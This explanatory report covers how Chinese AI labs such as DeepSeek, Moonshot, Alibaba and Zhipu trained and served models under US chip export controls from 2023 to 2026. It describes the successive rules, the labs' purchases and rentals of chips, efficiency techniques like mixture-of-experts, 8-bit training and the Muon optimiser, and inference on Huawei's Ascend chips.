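# How Chinese AI labs worked under a shortage of AI chips, 2023–2025

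## US chip rules and how the labs obtained Nvidia chips

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most important were graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia, on which most Chinese developers relied. The restrictions limited the computing power, or compute, that Chinese developers had to train and run models, just before ChatGPT set off a worldwide surge in demand for compute. Chinese companies continued to release competitive models, and most of the chips they used for those models still came from Nvidia.

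Six of China's best-known AI developers differ widely in size and wealth. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and has a research team called Seed. Baidu, which runs a search engine, makes the Ernie models. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade. Moonshot AI is a start-up known for its Kimi models. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is a start-up that makes the GLM models and sells mainly to businesses and government bodies.

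### Why a model needs many chips

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek's description of its own computer cluster, states that training a large model requires hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Even then, training on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) may take several weeks. A large model also needs more memory than a single chip has. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, fills close to a terabyte of GPU memory, and each Nvidia A100 chip in DeepSeek's cluster has 40 gigabytes, so holding a model of that size takes about 25 chips.

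Engineers therefore divide the work among the chips. They may give every chip a copy of the model and a different batch of text, give each chip some of the model's layers, or split single layers across chips. In every case the chips have to keep exchanging results, and they do no arithmetic while they wait for data. Arithmetic speed sets a cluster's maximum speed, but how close the cluster gets to it depends on memory (how much fits on a chip and how fast the chip can read it) and on the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. According to An and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Waiting has therefore become a larger part of the problem with each generation of hardware.

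Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, strains the hardware differently. The model stores intermediate values for every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them. For Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, these values take up 516 kilobytes per token (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025), so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs more than 50 gigabytes. The chip has to read the stored values to generate each new token but does little arithmetic on them, so memory bandwidth is usually the first limit.

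The speed of inference also depends on the links between chips when a model is spread over many of them. Zhao and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek-V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user if its chips communicated over an ordinary 400-gigabit data-centre network, and about 1,200 over the much faster links of Nvidia's GB200 system. Both figures are theoretical limits, and the difference comes almost entirely from the links. Inference and training also use the same chips, so a lab with a popular chatbot has fewer left for its next model.

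### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic performance and interconnect speed. This barred Chinese buyers from Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100.

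Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower links between chips. Zhao and colleagues report that the bandwidth of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips in one server, fell from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second on the H800. Nvidia also slowed the chip's high-precision arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. For about a year, Chinese labs could therefore legally buy chips with nearly all of the H100's useful computing speed but slower communication. DeepSeek later designed its models around this limitation.

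BIS judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and on 17 October 2023 it rewrote the test, dropping interconnect bandwidth as a criterion from 16 November. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, BIS now looked at a chip's total processing performance (a score that combines operations per second with the length of the numbers involved), that score divided by the chip's area, and whether the maker had designed or marketed the chip for data centres. A data-centre chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored 1,600 or more and its score was high for its area. The lower limit addressed an obvious workaround, buying weaker chips in larger numbers.

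The updated rules restricted the A800 and H800 because both chips had kept their arithmetic speed. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* described the change as aimed largely at these two chips. Nvidia took the opposite approach with its next model for China, the H20, cutting arithmetic speed to roughly a seventh of the H100's but keeping the memory and links fast. This made the H20 a poor chip for training but a reasonable one for inference. Chinese companies could buy it until the US imposed new restrictions in 2025.

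The 2022 controls covered shipments to China and Macau. The 2023 rule also required companies headquartered in China to get a licence to buy controlled chips anywhere, including through a foreign subsidiary. CSET gave the example of H100s for a Tencent office in Germany, where BIS would decide the application case by case. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. However, it covered only purchases, so Chinese companies could still rent the chips.

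### Chips bought before the rules

DeepSeek began with a large stock of Nvidia chips that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought before any restrictions existed. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili, 2023), the fund spent about 200 million yuan on its first cluster, Firefly I, which had 1,100 GPUs. Two years later it invested 1 billion yuan in Firefly II, which had about 10,000 A100s. By one Chinese magazine's count, at most five companies in China, including High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 GPUs in May 2023.

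Liang Wenfeng, who founded both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, told Yu that High-Flyer bought the chips mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. Trading alone would have needed only a few cards. He said the collection grew from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) quotes a business partner who told the *Financial Times* that when Liang talked of a 10,000-chip cluster, "we didn't take him seriously". None of this suggests that High-Flyer was stockpiling against export controls, though the controls later made its chips far more valuable.

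The cluster was also cheap, though its headline figure slightly overstates its performance. High-Flyer chose the version of the A100 that plugs into standard server slots over Nvidia's own DGX servers. An and colleagues report that each machine gave about 83 per cent of the performance of a DGX at 60 per cent of the price. The network was also simpler, using 122 switches instead of the 1,320 that a DGX cluster of the same size would have needed, which helped cut the total cost to about half that of a DGX cluster. This design made communication inside each server slow, but that mattered little for the smaller models of 2021, most of which fit easily into one chip's memory. When large language models arrived, the engineers had to add NVLink bridges between pairs of chips.

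The rules still limited DeepSeek even though it owned A100s. It trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. According to Zhao and colleagues, the cluster's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the company to just over two thousand.

### Bulk orders of permitted chips

The big internet companies had far more money than High-Flyer and spent it on the chips Nvidia could still sell them. In August 2023, Malay Mail (2023) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year for $1 billion, or about $10,000 a chip. They had reportedly bought another $4 billion of GPUs for delivery in 2024. Nvidia responded that internet and cloud companies spend billions on data-centre equipment every year and often order many months ahead, according to Yicai's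 *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*.

These figures are for orders and come from unnamed sources. Two months later BIS changed the rules, so any A800s or H800s due in 2024 would have needed a licence by the time they shipped. The 4 billion dollar figure is therefore better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what they received.

Chinese companies still bought many Nvidia chips in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought roughly 230,000 chips that year from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20 (Fortune, 2024). That was about as many chips as Meta bought (224,000), while Microsoft bought 485,000.

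The count is misleading because the Chinese totals include the H20, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips*. If all 230,000 chips had been H20s, they would have had about as much raw computing power as 35,000 H100s. Any stronger chips among them would raise that figure. The H20 also compares better with the H100 for inference, where memory matters more. ByteDance may well have had enough hardware to serve a very large number of users while having far less training capacity than Meta.

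Nvidia's sales are consistent with Omdia's estimates. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* puts the company's revenue from China in the first half of 2024 at $6.16 billion, 42.3 per cent more than a year earlier. Chinese companies were spending more even though the second round of controls had lowered the quality of the chips they could buy.

### Renting in China

Start-ups could not order on this scale, and many rented instead. Renting spared them the upfront expense, but An and colleagues estimated that about two years of cloud fees could equal the price of a dedicated cluster.

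In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) describe Chinese start-ups renting compute from domestic clouds such as Alibaba's and ByteDance's. They also found Moonshot recruiting someone to procure cloud capacity. Alibaba and ByteDance train models that compete with those of the start-ups, and in a shortage each chip they rent out is one that their own researchers cannot use.

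Some labs have begun to build their own computing centres. Moonshot advertised for staff to coordinate rented clouds with its own centres, and DeepSeek for someone to work at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The advertisements date from June 2026 and show what the companies plan, but not how much compute they have. Wu and colleagues also looked for mentions of foreign cloud services and found none.

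### Renting abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Chinese labs could also use Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Non-Chinese companies owned the chips, and the labs' engineers used them over the internet. This let labs use H100s or newer chips when the best chip they could import was the H20.

The practice rested on an old reading of export law. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Shipping a chip or handing over software counted as an export, but letting a customer run calculations on a chip that stayed where it was did not. CSET noted in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from foreign providers, including American ones.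 It expected Washington to take up the matter within a year, but Washington took three.

Individual deals rarely became public. In 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 6 November 2026) described Moonshot as looking for remote access to chips in Europe through neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

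Less than two weeks later, on 19 November, a new rule took effect. BIS (2026) said it was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies controlled chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. BIS did not declare renting itself to be an export.

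BIS set the limit at a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. BIS adds up data centres that share work over a network, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but excluded American-owned buyers.

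In the rule, BIS also disputes the legality of some earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely, though Morrison Foerster calls its assertions "contestable". Most lawyers had assumed that such rentals were lawful, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 support that view, but operators may still have to defend it.

The likely effect on the labs is known mainly through anonymous sources. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies, who said Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, and one source said the new rule could delay it into 2027. That model was already late, however, partly because American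 companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which may not happen if BIS grants licences or some rentals stay under the limit. Still, a doubling of the interval would mean that Moonshot had come to depend on foreign data centres for much of its training.

### Allegations of smuggling

Scarlett Yu (2026) reported allegations that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop its Kimi K3 model (*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). These allegations don't prove smuggling, because Moonshot could have rented the hardware abroad.

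In late July 2026, minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked online. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told the investors that larger internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Liang has not confirmed the minutes. He was reportedly furious about the leak and paused a funding round over it, so the meeting probably took place, but the wording remains unverified. In ChinaTalk's account he named no chip, supplier or quantity, so even if the minutes are accurate, they don't establish what DeepSeek had obtained or whether anyone had broken the law to supply it.

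## Training and serving models with fewer chips, 2024–2025

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a well-documented example of a Chinese lab training a competitive model on a small cluster. Its design reduces the arithmetic, memory and communication needed in several ways, at least one of which directly addresses the limits of the H800.

### How much computing DeepSeek-V3 needed

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Almost every layer contains 256 small networks called experts, plus one more that processes every token. A router scores each token against the 256 experts and sends it to the eight that match best. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

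A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic of training as six operations per active parameter per token. Two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

With all 671 billion parameters active, the same training would have taken about 18 times as many operations. That overstates the practical saving, because a developer could probably match V3 with a much smaller dense model, one that uses every parameter for every token. A fairer comparison is Meta's dense Llama 3 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Dion* (2025), a paper on training methods. By the same rule, it needed 11 to 12 times as many operations as V3. V3 nevertheless outperformed every other open model of the time in DeepSeek's own tests.

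The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The 57 days are consistent with the training speed that Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek measured, 273 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, and the later training stages account for the rest. All of these numbers come from DeepSeek.

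The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to repeat V3's final training run on rented chips, but developing V3 cost far more. The technical report excludes earlier research and trial experiments from the figure, which is based on rent and so also leaves out salaries, any failed earlier runs and the purchase of the chips. If two years of rent equal the purchase price, as An and colleagues estimated for a cluster of older A100s, the 2,048 chips would cost about $72 million to buy. DeepSeek also transferred reasoning skills to V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the cost table does not list the cost of training that model.

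### Storing less for each token

During inference, a model uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token to earlier ones. Each token has a "key" and a "value", and the model compares the new token with the earlier keys to decide how much of each value to use. Many attention heads do this in parallel in every layer, so the keys and values stored for every token soon fill a chip's memory.

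Many models save memory by letting several heads share keys and values. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, already used in DeepSeek-V2, compresses them instead. The model multiplies the vector that represents a token by a matrix to get a much shorter vector, and stores only this and a small record of the token's position. When it needs the keys and values, it uses other matrices to reconstruct them for all the heads from the short vector. The model learns these matrices during training, so it also learns which information to keep.

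Zhao and colleagues compared the memory that V3 needs with that of two dense models whose heads share keys and values:

| Model | Memory per token | Memory for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |

V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, or 576 numbers per layer, compared with about 7,000 in the token's vector. Storing less lets one chip hold more conversations or longer ones.

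V3 can also draft an extra token at each step. A small extra layer proposes the token after next, and the main model checks it. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of these proposals are correct, which makes answers appear 1.8 times as fast. However, the method slightly lowers the total number of tokens the cluster can produce, so it benefits users more than it saves chips.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

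Developers commonly train large models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory and in theory let a chip multiply twice as fast, but they cover a much smaller range of values. Engineers usually deal with this by scaling a whole table of numbers so that the largest one just fits. One unusually large number then pushes all the others towards zero, and the model loses detail.

DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, with intermediate results in groups of 128 and parameters in blocks of 128 by 128. It also had to correct for a weakness in the chip, which keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to a more precise 32-bit register after every 128 products. The most sensitive parts of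 the model, including attention and the router, stayed at higher precision.

To test the method, DeepSeek trained models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters with both kinds of arithmetic. The loss, which measures prediction error, differed by less than 0.25 per cent. DeepSeek did not repeat the comparison on V3 itself because of the cost.

Moonshot made a different choice on the same type of chip. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on a trillion-parameter model, the company stored some intermediate results as 8-bit numbers but did not calculate in that format, because early tests had suggested that doing so might make the model worse.

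### Working around slow links

Tensor parallelism splits single layers across chips, which must then combine their partial results within every layer before they can continue. This needs very fast links, and the H800's NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Zhao and colleagues give this as the reason DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when training V3. DeepSeek still used it selectively during inference to shorten delays.

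For training, the engineers divided the layers into 16 stages on different chips and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. They also saved memory by, for example, recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. Meta, by contrast, used tensor parallelism to split each layer of Llama 3 405B across eight chips. The comparison is imperfect because Llama 3 405B is a dense model, which has no experts to spread out and so needs tensor parallelism more.

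Spreading the experts across chips means that each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. In V3 this took about as long as the calculation, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, in which the chips process two small batches of text at once. One batch is in the forward pass, which makes predictions, and the other is in the backward pass, which works out corrections. While a chip calculates for one batch, the network carries data for the other.

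DualPipe requires a second copy of the parameters and uses 20 of each chip's processing units for communication. It also left about 2 seconds of idle time in each 20-second training step. Moonshot rejected DualPipe for Kimi K2 because the extra copy would have taken too much memory in such a large model. Moonshot used a different schedule to overlap calculation and communication.

DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Links between servers carry about a quarter as much data as NVLink carries inside them, and a token whose eight experts sit in eight servers has to cross the slower network eight times. DeepSeek therefore put 32 experts of each layer in each server and restricted every token to four servers. The sender transmits one copy of the token to each of those servers, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers, but the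 router sometimes cannot choose the eight experts that best match a token.

### Moonshot's optimiser and a sparser model

Moonshot's best-known saving came from changing the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into new parameter values. Most developers use AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together. It keeps a running average of the corrections to the matrix, M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon drops the strengths and uses UVᵀ, so that a few strong directions do not dominate what the model learns. It approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication because an exact calculation would be slow.

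Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) adapted the Muon optimizer to larger models in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They shrank the parameters slightly at every step to stop them from growing too large, and adjusted the size of each update to the shape of each parameter matrix. In their experiments, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52 per cent of the operations.

Other researchers have found smaller gains. Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford tuned each optimiser carefully before comparing them in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). The best ones, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models of 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The researchers concluded that many claims of a twofold gain came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing one setting in a popular AdamW recipe doubled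 its speed. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again measured a gain of about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon, though a modified version reached 20 to 30 per cent.

These models were far smaller than Kimi K2, and Muon may do better in large training runs, which process bigger batches of text between updates. In tests on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon continued to improve as batches grew, while AdamW did not. But *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that AdamW produces better models after fine-tuning once there is enough pre-training text. Muon probably saved Moonshot some computing, but the twofold figure is at the high end of the evidence.

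Muon also made large models less stable. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, some of the scores that attention computes from queries and keys rose above 1,000. Scores this high can cause the loss to jump or training to fail. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score S in each attention head after every update. If S is above 100, it scales down the weights that produce the queries and keys. In the simplest case, it multiplies both by √(100/S), which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the loss.

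K2 is also sparser than V3, using eight of 384 experts instead of eight of 256. Moonshot's small-scale experiments suggest that this change reduces the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.15. The company also halved the number of attention heads, from 128 to 64. Keeping 128 would have improved the loss by only about 1 per cent but increased the computation needed for inference by 83 per cent in conversations of 128,000 tokens.

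Other labs adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pre-trained with it.

### Sharing chips between models at Alibaba

Alibaba's cloud business offers customers thousands of models, most of which they rarely use. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 779 models on Alibaba's Model Studio platform. The least popular 94 per cent received 1.35 per cent of requests but took up 17.7 per cent of about 30,000 GPUs, because each model had its own chips, which sat idle between requests.

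Existing systems could switch a chip from one model to another only after finishing an answer, which took about 17 seconds on average. With 100 models and fewer than four requests a second in total, about 47 models would be busy at any moment, so each chip could serve only two or three models. Aegaeon can interrupt a model between tokens. It copies the stored keys and values to the server's main memory, loads another model, and returns to the first model in time to keep its answer flowing. Xiang and colleagues cut the switching time from as much as tens of seconds to under one second, and a chip could then serve up to seven models.

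In a trial lasting more than three months, Alibaba served 47 models with 213 H20s instead of 1,192, a saving of 82 per cent. Average use of the chips rose from between 13 and 34 per cent to 48 per cent. Going by the paper's description of the set-up, one copy of every model would fit on 104 chips, so the 1,192 included much spare capacity. The 979 chips saved equal only about 3 per cent of the 30,000 in the earlier analysis, and busy models would gain less from sharing. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says it has since deployed Aegaeon's core technologies in Model Studio.

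### Whether the shortage caused the efficiency

DeepSeek's avoidance of tensor parallelism is the design decision most clearly linked to export controls. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the H800's slower NVLink. Other features of V3 are harder to explain by export controls. The four-server limit reduces traffic on the network between servers, which was no slower than it would have been with H100s. The limit would have been useful with H100s too, because their faster NVLink would have made the gap between the two kinds of link even wider. Compressed attention saves memory, which Nvidia had not cut on the H800. The imprecise 8-bit sums are a weakness of Nvidia's whole Hopper generation.

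The labs' stated reasons also vary. Moonshot says in *Kimi K2* that it used Muon because high-quality text is scarce, and Xiang and colleagues' main argument for Aegaeon is that it lowers running costs. The link between Aegaeon and China's limited chip supply comes from Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. A chip shortage may still have played a part, since it is a good reason to cut costs. Moonshot also designed K2's training to run on any multiple of 32 servers because the number available can change.

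American developers with full access to Nvidia's chips use many of the same methods. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* describes an Nvidia model that activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, and reports that Muon works with 8-bit training. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time before V3, although Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier large open model that used it. Before the controls began, DeepSeek's parent company had already built its A100 cluster at about half the usual cost. The shortage gave Chinese labs a stronger reason to economise and determined some details of their designs, but they would probably have adopted sparse models and low precision anyway.

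More efficient training did not necessarily reduce the number of chips the labs needed. DeepSeek wrote that its savings let it "further scale up the model size without additional overhead". By the six-operations rule, Kimi K2 took about 8 per cent less arithmetic to pre-train than V3, but it had 54 per cent more parameters to hold in memory. Its successor, Kimi K3, was no longer especially cheap to use. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), running a standard set of tests on K3 cost 29 per cent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest model in the comparison, at 33 tokens per second.

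## Zhipu's blacklisting, the H20 restrictions and the turn to Chinese chips, from 2025

New methods helped the labs get more work out of each Nvidia chip, but in 2025 the chips became harder to buy. In January the United States blacklisted Zhipu, and in April it restricted the H20, the main Nvidia AI chip that other Chinese companies could still import without a licence. The labs moved some of their work, mostly inference, to Chinese chips. In mid-2026 they still seemed to depend on Nvidia for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

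### Zhipu on the Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence. The rule (Federal Register, 2025) covers all items subject to US export rules, including American products, foreign products with more than a small share of American content, and some foreign products made with American technology. Officials review licence applications with a "presumption of denial", which means they normally refuse them.

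The stated reason was that the companies advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice names no military project or customer. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), a senior official called the additions "a clear message that there are consequences" for supporting that modernisation. Zhipu replied, according to Reuters, that the decision lacked a "factual basis" and would have no substantial impact because the company had mastered the core technology of large language models.

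Earlier rules already stopped Zhipu from buying chips such as the H100 without a licence. The listing extended this requirement to all products covered by US export rules, whatever their performance. Other Chinese companies could still buy the H20 in January 2025, but Zhipu now needed a licence that it was unlikely to get. A committee of US government departments adds companies to the list by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. By the end of 2025 Zhipu had not applied for removal.

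Zhipu's first explanation was weak, because a company that has mastered the technology still needs chips. Before listing its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it gave investors a better one, saying it had bought nothing subject to US export rules since August 2023 and had no plans to build its own AI data centre. Instead, it bought computing services from cloud companies in China, which US rules did not cover at the time.

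The company's accounts show how much it depended on these suppliers:

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | R&D spending (million yuan) | Computing services within R&D (million yuan) | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 84 | 15 | 17% |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 | 312 | 59% |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | 1,553 | 71% |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 1,595 | 1,145 | 72% |

In 2024 Zhipu spent about five times its revenue on computing services for research and development. In the first half of 2025, just after its blacklisting, it spent 90 per cent more on these services than in the same period of 2024. Higher prices may explain some of the increase, but the blacklisting did not cut Zhipu off from compute.

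Zhipu was therefore largely right that the listing would have little immediate effect. It expected the effect to stay small only if the United States did not extend the rules. Its business still depended on other companies' ability to get chips, and it warned investors that disruptions or price changes at its suppliers could hurt it.

Zhipu mainly leased computing equipment in 2024 but mainly bought computing as a service in 2025, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* of Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's registered name. As a result, its capital expenditure fell from 462 million yuan to 75 million. Zhipu attributes the switch to services to its rapidly growing need for compute. Buying a service also suits a company that cannot easily receive American equipment, though Zhipu does not give this as a reason.

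### The H20 restrictions

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

By then the Chinese government had begun to discourage purchases. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip.

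Within five months, both governments had made the H20 an unreliable choice for anyone planning a data centre. Chinese chips were a more realistic substitute for the H20 than for Nvidia's best training chips. The H20 suits inference, which is easier to move to new hardware than pre-training.

### Why changing chips is difficult

Most AI code was built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which does not run directly on other companies' chips. Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips, has an equivalent called CANN. Many developers write their models in PyTorch, a more general framework, and CANN includes an adapter that lets PyTorch programs run on Ascend.

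*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says this makes moving existing programs "almost friction-free". The researchers work for Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models, so they have an interest in presenting the change as easy. They are probably right that an ordinary PyTorch program is easy to get running, but making it run fast takes more work.

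Speed depends on kernels, small programs that control how a chip carries out each operation. Engineers have to rewrite kernels made for CUDA and tune them to the new chip. Each Ascend 910 chip contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, and each die has 24 cores for multiplying matrices and 48 for simpler operations. A good kernel keeps both kinds of core busy. Zuo and colleagues wrote optimised kernels for their tests.

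The Ascend 910 also doesn't support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which DeepSeek used for part of V3's training. It does support 8-bit integers, so Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3, to that format. They report that the converted model was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. Training a model with 8-bit integers, rather than running a finished one, would be a separate problem, because the corrections to a model's parameters can be very small.

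Large training runs also need very reliable hardware and software. In pre-training, thousands of chips work together on one model, and a single failure can stop them all. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 2,000 would have about one failure a day. During inference, separate groups of chips can serve different users, so a failure usually affects only one group. A lab can also move its inference to new chips gradually and switch back if something goes wrong.

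Chinese chips are also in limited supply, partly because the United States has restricted their production. Reuters reported that a chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips.

In January 2025, on the day it announced Zhipu's listing, the US government extended controls to more chip factories and to the companies that package chips, and tightened restrictions on memory used in AI processors. The rule that listed Zhipu also listed a Chinese company that was helping to develop lithography, the technology that prints circuits onto silicon. These measures made Huawei and other Chinese designers more dependent on factories in China and made it harder for those factories to improve.

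### Inference on Huawei's CloudMatrix384

Huawei built CloudMatrix384 as a single large system with very fast links between its chips. It contains 384 Ascend 910 chips in 48 servers, along with 192 general-purpose processors. Zuo and colleagues report that the bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within a server, whereas in DeepSeek's H800 cluster it was about three-quarters lower.

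This takes a lot of networking hardware. The system has 448 switch chips, which is more than its number of AI chips. Each server has seven, which connect to the other 112 in separate racks.

The fast network suits mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1. Zuo and colleagues spread the experts over as many as 320 dies, or 160 chips, so that each die holds just one expert and none has to wait for another on the same die. On slower links, moving tokens between so many chips could take long enough to cancel out the gain.

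The system also divides inference between two groups of chips. One group processes the user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic. The other generates the answer token by token, which depends more on memory. A shared pool of memory holds the keys and values from earlier text, and every chip can read from it at about the same speed. The system can therefore send a new request to any free chip, wherever in the pool those keys and values are stored.

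Zuo and colleagues set their results beside the speeds of DeepSeek's own service on Nvidia H800s:

| Task | Ascend 910 in CloudMatrix384 | Nvidia H800 at DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 6,688 tokens per second per chip | 4,026 tokens per second per chip |
| Writing answers | 1,943 tokens per second per chip | 1,850 tokens per second per chip |

The H800 figure for prompts leaves out text that DeepSeek had already processed and stored. Even so, the comparison does not prove that the Ascend chip is faster. Huawei ran a controlled test with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's figures come from a live service, where requests vary in length and arrive unevenly.

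The Ascend figure for writing answers also depends on the time allowed for each token. It applies to a limit of 50 milliseconds, which gives each user at least 20 tokens per second. When Zuo and colleagues cut the limit to 15 milliseconds, the chip's total output fell by 72 per cent, to 538 tokens per second.

Zuo and colleagues also claim that CloudMatrix384 produces more tokens than H100 and H800 systems for each unit of arithmetic speed. This measure favours chips with slower arithmetic, because memory often limits the speed of text generation. It also leaves out the cost of the chips, the network and the electricity.

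The results are still good evidence that Ascend chips can run a large, competitive model at a useful speed. Zuo and colleagues tested only inference, so the results don't show how well the chips would handle weeks of pre-training.

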